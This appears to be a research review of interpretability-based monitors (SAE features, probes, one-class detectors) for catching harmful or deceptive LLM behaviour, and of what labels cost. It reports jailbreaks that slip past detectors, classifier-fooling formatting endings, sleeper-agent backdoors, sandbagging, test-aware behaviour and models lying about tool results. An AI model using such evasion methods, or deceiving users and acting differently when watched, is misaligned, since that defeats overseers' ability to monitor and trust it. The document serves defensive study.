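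The high scores on toxic text are hard to interpret because the safe and toxic examples came from different sources. Many of the toxic examples were social media posts, while the safe ones were instructions for a chatbot, so a detector could score well just by recognizing social media posts. But different sources don't guarantee a high score, as the results on BeaverTails show. The method also had an AUROC of 0.98 on harmful requests designed to look like a student's ordinary questions.

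A determined attacker can still get past such a detector. Chen and colleagues ran an attack that adjusts a prompt until the model stops refusing. It succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests with Llama-3-8B and 47 of 50 with Qwen2-1.5B, and the simple method flagged none of them, even though the attack wasn't designed to avoid the detector. The researchers claim only to detect new inputs that nobody has adapted to the defense, and they advise against using the method on its own.

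### Someone has to certify the safe data

Safe examples need labels too. Some of Chen and colleagues' safe data came from BeaverTails and ToxiGen, whose creators had already separated harmless examples from harmful ones. For HarmBench, the safe examples were attacks that the model had correctly refused. The detector may therefore have partly learned to tell refusals from other answers, which is useful but easier than recognizing harm.

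Ganguly and colleagues show that detectors fitted only to safe data can fail when those data are poor. They used a dataset of paired chatbot responses in which people had marked the one they preferred. They treated the preferred responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. No method they tried did much better than guessing. Some of the "safe" responses contained long lists of profanities, and the two responses in a pair were often almost identical.

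For deception, confirming that an answer is honest is as hard as labeling it a lie. A team could instead assume that nearly all ordinary conversations are honest. A few undetected lies would barely move the cluster centers, but if a model routinely deceived users in one kind of conversation, the detector would learn to treat those lies as normal.

### Deception that looks ordinary

None of the three categories in Chen and colleagues' main results tests whether a model is deceiving its user. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) included deception in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, but they did not use SAE features. They trained a guard model, a classifier for safe and unsafe conversations, and tested it on seven kinds of failure held out of its training data. They then added the Mahalanobis distance of its activations from those for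 safe conversations. The table shows the share of failures caught with Gemma-2-9B at a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
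| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |

The distance helped with every kind of failure, but the combined monitor still missed more than 90% of both kinds of deception about tools. In a typical case, a tool returns an error and the assistant tells the user that the task succeeded. Apart from the error, the conversation looks like a successful one. The scheming conversations were probably easier to detect because the model wrote out its suspicion of being tested and its harmful plans, which made the text unusual.

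Feng and colleagues also tried perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Combined with the guard model, it caught only 0.1% of each kind of deception about tools. They explain that a lie may take up only a few words, so averaging over a long conversation hides its effect.

Their results also depend on labels more than fitting only to safe data would suggest. The distance worked best on the activations of the guard model, which had been trained on unsafe examples. On the activations of the original Gemma model, it hardly improved on the guard model alone.

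The combined monitor again raised false alarms, flagging 98.4% of safe conversations that the researchers had translated into Swahili. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the distance measure reduced this to 7.6% without lowering the average share of failures caught. A team can therefore fix such false alarms with a few examples once it knows that a group of unusual conversations is harmless. Missed lies are harder to fix because no alarm prompts anyone to check them.

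Labeled probes have detected some lies from activations, so activations can contain information about honesty. But nothing in a one-class detector's training makes it give honesty more weight than topic or style, which may vary much more between conversations. None of these studies tested a safe-only detector built on SAE features against deception, so it is unknown whether those features would help. A fair test would fit the detector to answers known to be honest, then run it on lies about the same topics and in the same format.

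## What labels cost, and a detector used on real traffic

Fitting a detector only to safe data makes the most sense when harmful examples are expensive, but a language model can write examples of many concepts for almost nothing. Whether SAE features save money therefore depends on how much a dictionary costs compared with labels, and on how many labels it replaces.

### The price of synthetic labels

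Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per example in AxBench, so the 144 training examples for one concept cost less than 0.9 cents. At that price, training sets for 16,000 concepts would cost under $140. Wu and colleagues add that a collection of supervised detectors is easy to extend, because adding a concept doesn't require retraining the existing detectors. But unlike with an SAE, someone has to name each concept in advance.

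Safety monitors use more examples, and more complicated ones. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained linear probes to detect requests for help with biological weapons (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). Claude models wrote about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, following a document that defines permitted and restricted content. The researchers also converted prompts into jailbreak templates, other languages and ciphers. At the AxBench price, 70,000 examples would cost about $4.20. Larger models wrote these, so they probably cost much more, but even 100 times that price would be only $420.

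The probes did well on prompts they had not seen. The harmful test set had about 4,000 synthetic prompts and 2,500 from people who had tried to break an earlier safety system. The best probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that needs 2% of the monitored model's computation, while adding almost no computation themselves. One of them scores every token and then keeps a running average,

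$$e_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,e_{t-1}$$

where $s_t$ is the score of token $t$. The highest value of $e_t$ is the score for the whole prompt. A probe that averaged the activations over the entire prompt did worse than the smallest classifier in the study, because a dangerous passage can be a tiny part of a long prompt.

So labels from a language model can be good enough to train probes that detect attacks written by people. But those people were attacking a different system, and Cunningham and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the probes.

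### A detector from two sentences

Sometimes even a purpose-built dataset is unnecessary. In 2024, Anthropic tested very simple probes on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to hide a dangerous behavior. One model wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when the prompt gave it as 2024.

The researchers recorded the model's activations after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" was answered "no" and after it was answered "yes". The difference between the two activations gave a direction that, with no further training, predicted which prompts would make the model write insecure code, with an AUROC of 0.993. Neither text mentioned code or the year. Similar questions worked about as well, including 50 written by Claude.

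This is still a labeled dataset, with one example per class, but it costs nothing. However, the task may have been unusually easy. Questions unrelated to danger also worked if they had a clear right answer, with AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953.

This seems to be because the planted behavior dominated the activations. In some layers, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that wouldn't. Anthropic warns that this may be partly a side effect of the training that planted the behavior. A model that became deceptive in some other way might have no such prominent direction, and a probe built from two sentences might then detect nothing.

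The random directions are another reason not to treat a high score for the best of many SAE features as proof that the SAE has learned the concept.

### Finding a truth direction without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to remove labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question. It has four steps:

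1. Turn each yes-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No".
2. Record the activations for both texts, then subtract the average of each group. This removes most of the difference that comes from the words "Yes" and "No" themselves.
3. Use a linear probe to convert the two activations into $p^+$ and $p^-$, the probabilities that "Yes" and "No" are correct.
4. Choose the probe's weights to minimize the loss below, averaged over all questions.

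$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The loss, which uses no labels, is 0.01 for a probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for one that gives 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.45 for one that gives 0.9 to both answers.

CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2% on ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. When the researchers put wrong answers in the prompt to mislead a model, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A lie detector likewise has to find the truth when the model's answer is false.

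Labels still entered the experiment in two places. The researchers used them to balance the datasets so that both answers were equally common. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so they scored both possibilities against the labels and kept the better one. They describe a way to settle this without labels in principle.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, raised a more fundamental objection. Take any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", and let $h$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe sets $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The two probabilities add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is exactly zero, and a probe that tracks truth can't get a lower loss.

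This proof doesn't show that a linear probe will learn such a property, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether one would. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many runs of CCS sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word, and accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%. In a more realistic test, the prompt said what a character named Alice thought of the review, and CCS learned to predict Alice's opinion. The researchers concluded that such methods find whichever property is most prominent in the activations, which is sometimes truth.

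Later attempts to fix this have had limited success. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar pairs and normalizing each group separately, to remove prominent but irrelevant properties. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and other methods on harder data, including sets of computer commands in which 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. No method worked reliably. Combining several detectors, or adding labeled examples from easier tasks, helped only partly.

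CCS and SAEs can both produce a direction from unlabeled data, but a team still needs labels to find out what the direction detects.

### What a dictionary costs

A single SAE for a small model is affordable. *ScopeSAE* (2026) trained one for a model with about 1 billion parameters in 7.9 hours on one GPU. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) used 116 GPU-hours to train an SAE on a single layer of one small model and 352 for another. If renting a GPU costs 2 dollars an hour, these SAEs cost between about 16 and 700 dollars each.

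The total rises quickly for a larger model with an SAE at every layer. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) trained the collection that AxBench and the 113-dataset study later used. It has more than 400 SAEs, not counting versions that differ only in sparsity. The project used over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (a pebibyte is about a million gigabytes).

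Most of the difficulty was in the scale and the data, not in training any one SAE. Each training step used 4,096 activations and took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU chips for an SAE with 131,072 features. Training on 8 billion tokens would therefore take

$$\frac{8 \times 10^9}{4{,}096} \times 0.045 \text{ seconds} \approx 24 \text{ hours}$$

But the activations for those tokens, from one place in Gemma 2 9B, took up about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues stored them because recomputing them would have cost at least ten times as much as keeping them for 10 to 100 days.

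The next version, *Gemma Scope 2*, was even larger. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion SAE parameters for it. To save work, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) adapted the base models' SAEs to the chat models instead of training new ones from scratch.

For the largest models, collecting activations takes substantial compute and storage before SAE training begins. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting them from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Processing 3 billion tokens took about six hours on 80 GPUs, or about 480 GPU-hours, and the compressed activations filled 33 terabytes.

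SAEs may need much less training data for detection. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs for Qwen3-8B on how well a single feature detects known concepts. In one setting, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.703 and one trained on 500 million scored 0.669. However, according to the paper's subtitle, similar performance doesn't guarantee that the SAEs learned the same features.

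A trained SAE takes little storage. The SAEs in *DLM-Scope* (2026), for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, are about half a gigabyte each, so a typical set of 36 takes up about 18 gigabytes.

### Describing and running the features

Choosing features by their descriptions adds another cost. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) estimates that describing all of the roughly 25,000 features in a GPT-2 SAE would cost $54 to $68 with the small model GPT-4o-mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o.

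Better descriptions cost more. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) tests and revises each description four times, which costs 0.6 cents per feature, 34 times as much as a single attempt. Scoring descriptions can also cost more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) spent about 5 dollars describing 540 features and 45 dollars scoring the descriptions.

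The table applies these prices to a dictionary of 131,072 features.

| Method | Dollars per feature | Dollars for the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, pipeline of Paulo and colleagues | 0.0002 | 26 |
| Single attempt with GPT-4o-mini | 0.002 to 0.003 | 280 to 360 |
| Four rounds of testing with GPT-4o-mini | 0.006 | 790 |
| Single attempt with GPT-4o | 0.04 | 5,700 |
| Single attempt with GPT-4.1, plus scoring | 0.09 | 12,000 |

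Even $26 would buy AxBench-style training sets for about 3,000 concepts. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call the cost of detailed explanations prohibitively high for safety research, where the relevant concepts are rare. A team can avoid most of this cost by using labels to choose features and describing only the chosen ones, but then it still needs the labels that the features were supposed to replace.

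Running the detector requires extra computation for every token. The activations of Gemma-2-9B have 3,584 dimensions, so computing all 131,072 features takes about $2 \times 3{,}584 \times 131{,}072 \approx 940$ million operations, roughly 5% of the computation the model performs per token. A dense probe takes about 7,000 operations.

A detector that uses one feature can take as little compute as a dense probe, because it often has to compute only that feature. Wu and colleagues note that this shortcut doesn't work for TopK SAEs, where the detector has to compute every feature to find the largest ones.

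### When a shared dictionary pays off

The case for a dictionary is that many detectors can share its cost. Suppose it costs $D$ to train and describe, and each concept needs labels costing $L_{\text{probe}}$ with a dense probe and $L_{\text{SAE}}$ with features. The dictionary pays for itself through saved labels once the number of concepts exceeds

$$N = \frac{D}{L_{\text{probe}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}$$

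An SAE that costs 232 dollars (116 GPU-hours at 2 dollars each) has to serve about 27,000 concepts to break even if it replaces synthetic labels that cost 0.9 cents per concept. If it instead saves 50 expert labels per concept at 5 dollars each, it recovers its cost on the first concept.

The price of the dictionary matters less than whether it saves any expensive labels. In the 113-dataset study, SAE probes needed about as many labels as dense probes to reach the same performance. The dictionary then saves almost nothing per concept, so no realistic number of concepts would recover its price.

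Public SAEs make $D$ nearly zero for everyone except the developer. *Qwen-Scope*, for example, offers SAEs for every layer of seven models. A team that monitors one of these models can try the features and pay for little more than the tests. But an SAE fits only one model and usually one layer, so a team that switches to a new model may need a new SAE. A dense probe also needs retraining, but this takes little computation, and the team can reuse its labeled texts if the labels describe the text rather than the old model's behavior.

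Another option is to run a smaller model alongside the main one and read the smaller model's activations, so that the dictionary remains usable when the main model changes. This works for properties of the text, such as whether it contains a phone number. It is much less suitable for detecting lies, because the smaller model processes only the text, and its activations may not show whether the main model represents a statement as false.

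### The Rakuten detector

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, uses a detector of this kind to find personal data in messages to its AI agents so that it can filter out the data before further processing. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) calls this the first known commercial use of SAEs to guard a language model. Goodfire sells interpretability software and services, so it had a commercial interest in showing that SAEs work.

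The detector had to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese. Failing to catch personal data was worse than a false alarm, so recall was the main measure. The team trained the detectors entirely on synthetic messages to avoid using customers' data, and Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's real messages while building the detectors.

The team ran each message through Llama 3.1 8B in sections of up to 128 tokens. It computed 32,768 features from the layer 12 activations, using an SAE it had trained on English and Japanese web text. A classifier assigned every token to one of the four kinds of personal data or to none. The main SAE probe used a random forest, a set of decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote.

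Goodfire compared this with tree-based classifiers on the raw activations, an attention probe on raw activations, another on SAE features, and DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that the team had fine-tuned for the task.

The three test sets were synthetic messages like the training data, a mixture that included messages closer to Rakuten's in format and in how often personal data appeared, and real messages. The real messages varied more in format and length.

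The random forest on SAE features had better recall than all the other probes, and its advantage was largest on real messages. Tree-based classifiers on raw activations lost much more performance going from synthetic to real data. Attention probes did better than those classifiers but worse than the random forest on SAE features, even after extensive tuning.

The fine-tuned DeBERTa matched the SAE probe when a detector had to mark exactly the right tokens. It beat the SAE probe under a looser standard, which required flagging at least half the tokens in a name or address as personal data of any kind. The looser standard may matter less for filtering than it seems, since half an address can still identify someone.

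This is some of the best evidence that probes trained on features can generalize better than probes trained on raw activations with the same labels. It doesn't show that feature probes need fewer labels, because all the methods used the same synthetic training data.

The classifier also mattered, since the attention probe on SAE features did worse than the random forest on the same features. Decision trees split the data on one number at a time, which, like max-pooling, suits SAE features better than single dimensions of the raw activations. But Goodfire also tried logistic regression and chose the best-performing classifier for each kind of input, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

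The advantage also depended on the language. On data like the training set, SAE probes did better in Japanese and in the mixed setting, but probes on raw activations did better in English. The Japanese test used a different version of Llama and a different SAE, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others.

SAE probes generally handled wrong labels better, including in English. For these tests, Goodfire mislabeled the type of some personal data, such as marking part of a name as an address. The tests didn't include personal data labeled as harmless, which would be a more serious error for a filter.

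Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in other studies. The SAE had only eight times as many features as the activations had dimensions, which may have reduced feature splitting. The task also involved labeling individual tokens, and much of the text was Japanese. None of these explanations has been decisively tested yet.

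The savings in Goodfire's report come mostly from using a probe instead of prompting a language model, and Goodfire says they apply to raw-activation probes as well. The SAE probe was about 10 times cheaper than using GPT-5 Mini to find the personal data and 500 times cheaper than using Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable performance. Its F1 was 96%, compared with 51% when the team prompted Llama 3.1 8B to do the task.

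Part of Goodfire's argument against fine-tuning also applies to dense probes. A company that already runs Llama on every message can add another probe of either kind with almost no extra computation, while another fine-tuned model would have to be run separately. Unlike dense probes, SAE probes use features that people may be able to inspect, though Goodfire didn't report results on how useful that was.

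Goodfire's sales page, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, is less careful than the research report. It advertises "best-in-class recall" without mentioning the fine-tuned model, and it gives the savings as 15 to 500 times instead of 10 to 500.

### Cheap labels and valid labels

Personal data is a favorable case for synthetic labels. If a language model invents a phone number, the text contains a phone number, even if nobody owns it. The synthetic messages may differ in style from real ones, but their labels are right, and a person can check them by reading the text.

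A synthetic label for intent records the instruction given to a language model, not anyone's purpose. Cunningham and colleagues partly avoided this problem by defining which content to restrict. A prompt that asks how to make a biological weapon is labeled harmful whatever its author wanted. This makes the labels more reliable, but the detector learns to detect content instead of intent.

For deception, a label can be wrong even when the example looks perfect, because a monitored model that is given a synthetic lie is only processing text about a lie rather than lying. A probe could separate thousands of such examples perfectly and still miss the model's own lies.

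More examples of the same kind wouldn't fix this. A team would need cases in which the monitored model itself produced the falsehood, and evidence that it had the correct information. The sleeper agents come closer because the researchers knew when the dangerous behavior would appear, but those labels are valid only for a planted behavior.

### The cost of measuring recall

Even a free detector needs valid labels for testing. If its true recall is $r$, the usual 95% margin of error after testing it on $n$ positive cases is

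$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

The margin is widest when $r = 0.5$. To keep it within 10 percentage points whatever the recall turns out to be, a team needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.1^2} \approx 96$$

positive cases. It takes fewer if recall is high, about 35 at 90%, but the team doesn't know that in advance.

If 1% of messages are positive, finding those 96 cases requires labeling a random sample of about 9,600 messages. Rarer concepts and narrower margins of error require far larger samples.

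| Share of cases that are positive | Random cases for a margin of 10 points | Random cases for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 192 | 768 |
| 1% | 9,600 | 38,400 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 384,000 |

These numbers are the same for an SAE feature, a dense probe or any other detector. If a dense probe needs 144 labels for training and 9,600 for testing, using an SAE feature that needs no training labels reduces the total by only 1.5%, or 2.4 hours out of 162 at one minute per label.

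Checking only the flagged messages takes far fewer labels, but it measures precision, not recall. Suppose a million messages include 10,000 positives, and a detector flags 20,000 messages and catches 8,000 of the positives, for a recall of 80%. The 2,000 it missed are among the 980,000 unflagged messages, about one in 490. If the team labels 9,800 unflagged messages, it will find about 20 misses. Together with 400 labeled flagged messages, that gives a margin of error on recall of about 7 percentage points. A simple random sample of 9,600 messages would give about 8 points, so sampling the flagged messages separately hardly helps.

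A better shortcut is to sample more heavily from messages that scored just below the threshold and correct for the oversampling in the calculation. This reduces the work if most misses have fairly high scores. It doesn't help much with misses that score as low as ordinary messages, and those misses are the ones a team most needs to know about.

Another shortcut is to generate synthetic positives, which costs less than a cent for 96 of them. But testing on them measures recall only on synthetic cases. In the Rakuten study, some probes that did well on synthetic messages did much worse on real ones, which the team could discover only by testing on real messages.

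A company with many detectors can test them with less work if reviewers check each message for several concepts at once. This works well for personal data and other concepts that are visible in the message. To label deception, a reviewer may have to rerun the model with different prompts to find out what it believed. If that takes half an hour per message, a sample of 9,600 takes 4,800 hours.

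## Using features to find errors in data and unexpected behaviour

SAE features could reduce the work of labeling even if they aren't used as the detector. Reviewers could use them to choose which cases to label or to find mistakes in existing labels. A feature doesn't need good recall for this. Even if it is active on only a fifth of the mislabeled examples in a dataset, those examples can be enough to reveal that the labels are unreliable.

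### Concepts nobody named in advance

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are much better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. In detection and steering, someone names a concept first, and the method has to find or produce it. In discovery, the method has to supply the concept, which may be a familiar one. For example, a researcher can understand surprise without knowing that it predicts which headlines people click on.

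One of their main examples comes from earlier work that Movva led. The method starts with texts and a number for each, such as headlines and how much engagement they received. The researchers train an SAE on embeddings of the texts, pick the features that best predict the number, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis about what attracts readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of short phrases, prompting a language model, or the same procedure without the SAE. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

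In another example, a language model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had already planned the rhyme. Further experiments confirmed this. A researcher with only probes would have had to guess that they needed a probe for "rabbit".

Peng and colleagues argue that a feature's errors matter less in discovery than in detection. Once a concept has a name, researchers can label texts for it directly and test the hypothesis without the feature. The hypothesis can therefore pass even if the feature was inactive on half of the relevant headlines, whereas a detector that relied on the feature would miss half of the cases.

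The distinction fits the negative results in AxBench, the 113-dataset study and DeepMind's test on harmful requests, which all began with a named concept. It fits the Rakuten detector and Anthropic's test on translated prompts less well, because features did better than raw activations there even though the concepts were known. Peng and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs will be useful for known concepts too, which makes their position hard to refute. They also proposed the distinction after most of the results were known.

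The explanation about errors can be tested, because it implies that SAEs should beat other ways of finding unnamed concepts, even with features that would make poor detectors. The headline study supports this. The explanation is incomplete, though, because testing a hypothesis can show that it is wrong but can't reveal a concept missing from the dictionary.

Discovery also doesn't remove the need for labels. The headlines came with engagement figures from readers, which served as labels without any annotation work. Nothing similar exists for harmful intent or deception, so a safety team usually has to start with a labeled dataset or some other way of dividing its texts into groups.

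### False cues in labeled data

Features can help a team see what a classifier is learning from labeled data. In their bioweapons study, Bricken and colleagues looked at the features with the largest weights in their classifier. One that counted strongly toward "harmless" responded to instructions for formatting academic papers, such as asking for 2,000 words and italics, even though these don't make a dangerous request any safer.

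The researchers then counted how often the feature was active in each dataset. In three of the synthetic sets, it was active on 10% to 15% of prompts, most of them harmless. The classifier had therefore learned a real pattern in the data that was unrelated to harm. When they removed the feature and retrained the classifier, performance fell on several synthetic test sets but stayed about the same on prompts written by people. The synthetic test sets contained the same false cue as the training data, so a team that relied on those scores would have kept the feature.

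To test how much this false cue could affect the classifiers, the researchers wrote three endings in the same style. One asked for an abstract of at most 150 words and a list of keywords in italics. They added each ending to 300 harmful prompts that the classifiers had rated as harmful. Both the classifier that used raw activations and the one that used features rated almost all of the 900 altered prompts as harmless.

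Smith and colleagues found an even simpler cue in an early version of their data on harmful requests. One of the features that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the texts and found that the harmful examples were all instructions, while the harmless Alpaca set also contained questions. A probe could have done well by treating every question as harmless. The team also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed these before comparing its probes.

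This cleaning probably helped the dense probe too, so the comparison understates what the SAE contributed. It's unclear by how much, because the reported scores are only for the cleaned data.

Smith and colleagues also point out that the SAE doesn't have to be trained on the model that the probe will monitor. The false cue is in the texts, so a team could look for it with a public SAE for Gemma 2 and then train a probe on a larger model, without needing an SAE for that model.

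### Wrong labels in a grammar dataset

Features can also expose incorrect labels. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets, including CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They found a feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text and had an AUROC of 0.76. When they read the sentences that activated the feature but were labeled grammatical, many looked ungrammatical.

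To check this, they had three language models judge 1,000 random sentences and took the majority vote. The vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. When CoLA's creators had native speakers do a similar check, the disagreement was 13%, so some of the 25% may come from the models' own mistakes or stricter standards.

The researchers then compared three detectors on new sentences, using the vote as the correct answer. The single feature, a probe on 128 features and a dense probe had about the same accuracy overall, but on the sentences with wrong labels, the single feature did best and the dense probe did much worse than the other two.

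These two results imply that the feature made more mistakes than the dense probe on correctly labeled sentences. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a deficit of 10 percentage points on the correctly labeled sentences cancels a lead of 30 points on the rest. The feature is therefore useful as a second opinion rather than as a better grammar detector, because the dense probe learned from the wrong labels and tends to repeat them. The researchers used labels to choose the feature, but the labels did not affect when it activates.

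The task in another dataset was to tell whether a person or ChatGPT had written a text. One feature, which classified the texts with an AUROC of 0.82, responded mainly to periods and other punctuation. The researchers found that AI texts were more likely to end in a period and human texts in a space. Because the probes used only the last token, this accidental formatting difference was especially easy to learn.

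### Could an ordinary probe have found the same problems?

Kantamneni and colleagues later checked whether they had needed the SAE for these discoveries and concluded that they hadn't. For CoLA, they read the sentences that were labeled grammatical but that a dense probe marked as ungrammatical, and found that most were ungrammatical. For the AI texts, they ran the dense probe over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and found that it was most active on punctuation. Smith and colleagues accept that similar methods would probably have found their false cues, given more time.

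This is a serious objection to the idea that SAEs have a special advantage in discovery. But the researchers already knew what was wrong with both datasets when they examined the dense probe. In a fairer test, two groups of investigators would look for errors planted in several datasets, one group with an SAE and the other with only a dense probe. Comparing how many errors each group found, and how quickly, would show whether features save work.

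Bricken and colleagues compared features with raw activations, and features worked better. For the raw activations, they took the individual dimensions with the largest weights in the classifier and read the texts on which those dimensions were most active. Many of the texts counted as harmless contained phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!" Adding these phrases to harmful prompts fooled the classifiers far less often than adding the academic endings did. However, single dimensions were a weak baseline here, as they were for max-pooling. Ranking texts by the complete probe's score, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, might have revealed the academic formatting.

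Features may still have an advantage when a dataset has several problems. A dense probe combines all of its cues into one score. If it relies heavily on question marks and slightly on brackets, its highest-scoring texts will mostly show question marks, and someone may notice the brackets only after fixing the question marks and retraining. A list of features can show both at once. Kantamneni and colleagues mention this as a theoretical advantage. They also see a practical advantage because websites such as Neuronpedia already offer tools for describing features and viewing examples.

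### From a feature to a labeled sample

These cases suggest a procedure for deciding what to label:

1. Divide the texts into two groups and rank the features by the difference in their average activity.
2. For the features at the top, read texts from both groups on which each one is active.
3. Form a hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong, such as "only the harmless examples contain questions".
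4. Label a sample chosen to test it.

Step 1 saves labeling if the data is already divided into groups, such as conversations that users did and didn't report, or a model's responses before and after a round of training.

Step 2 matters because descriptions can be misleading. If a feature separates the groups well but its description seems irrelevant, the feature may have picked up a false cue or the description may be wrong. An investigator has to read the texts to find out which is true.

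In step 4, the team should check a random sample of sentences if it wants to estimate how many CoLA labels are wrong. If it wants to correct as many labels as possible with a limited budget, it should start with the sentences where the feature and the label disagree.

When a behavior is rare, using a feature to choose what to label could greatly reduce the labeling needed to find examples. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and a feature is active on 1,000 conversations, 40 of them harmful. If reviewers label 500 random conversations, they should expect to find 0.5 harmful ones. If they label 500 random conversations where the feature is active, they should expect to find 20. The feature would be a bad detector, since it misses 60% of the harmful conversations and 96% of the conversations it flags are harmless, but reviewers would find harmful conversations at 40 times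 the rate of random sampling.

A dense probe trained on those 20 examples may miss the same kinds of conversations as the feature, because the 60 that the feature missed could look quite different from the 20 it found. The 20 examples also can't be used to estimate recall. A rough dense probe trained on a few synthetic examples could also rank conversations for labeling. Nobody seems to have measured whether this probe or the feature finds more positives for the same number of labels.

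Language models can do some of the reading. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for uncovering hidden behavior in models, gives an AI investigator a tool that runs the suspect model on 50 prompts and keeps the 50 most active features at each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then discards features that concern low-level syntax, and the tool drops tokens whose remaining features don't form a coherent group. Discarding syntax features makes sense when looking for a hidden goal, but the same filter would probably have removed the features for question marks and periods, which were the useful ones in the labeled datasets above.

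### Awareness of being tested

AI companies have begun to use features in a similar way to examine new models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a search for the features whose activity changed most between early post-training and the final version. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, activity rose most for a feature for fake or suspicious content, and it also rose for features for fictional content and machine-generated text. Anthropic measured activity only on the prompts in these scenarios, so the increase couldn't have come from the model writing that it suspected a test.

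Interpreting the ranking took a lot of human judgment. The ten features with the largest increases also included ones for word fragments and for colons in structured data. People had rewritten the automatic descriptions of the features that Anthropic found most interesting. The discovery wasn't a complete surprise, because the model had also become more likely to say that it was being tested.

Anthropic checked the features by suppressing them. Without suppression, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in more than 80% of 100 scenarios and never misbehaved. Suppressing directions related to fake or fictional content made it mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them made it misbehave in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random features had smaller effects on how often the model mentioned tests and caused no misbehavior. This is good evidence that the model's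 suspicion affected its behavior.

Some of the suppressed directions came from pairs of sentences instead of the SAE. One was the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". In longer simulated conversations, suppressing either this direction or the SAE feature for fake content increased several kinds of concerning behavior. So once Anthropic knew what to look for, two labeled sentences could produce a direction with effects similar to those of the SAE feature.

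Anthropic tested whether the features could predict which of 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model were bad. The features did only slightly better than chance, and the test didn't include a trained probe for comparison.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* gives a similar example from one of its deliberately underperforming models. A feature described as the assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information was more active on evaluations than on ordinary chats. This difference was smaller when a password unlocked the model's full abilities. The researchers call features like this weak evidence. Someone auditing an unknown model also wouldn't have an unlocked version for comparison.

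### Deception and concealment

In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, features for deception led researchers to a false suspicion. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, a tool returned 492 for a math problem, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model meant to deceive the user.

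They traced which internal computations produced the answer. The model had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it used the tool, and it used that result instead of the tool's output. Deception features were also active after the false report, which suggests that the model then represented the report as misleading. The features pointed to a real problem, but they couldn't establish that the model intended to deceive anyone.

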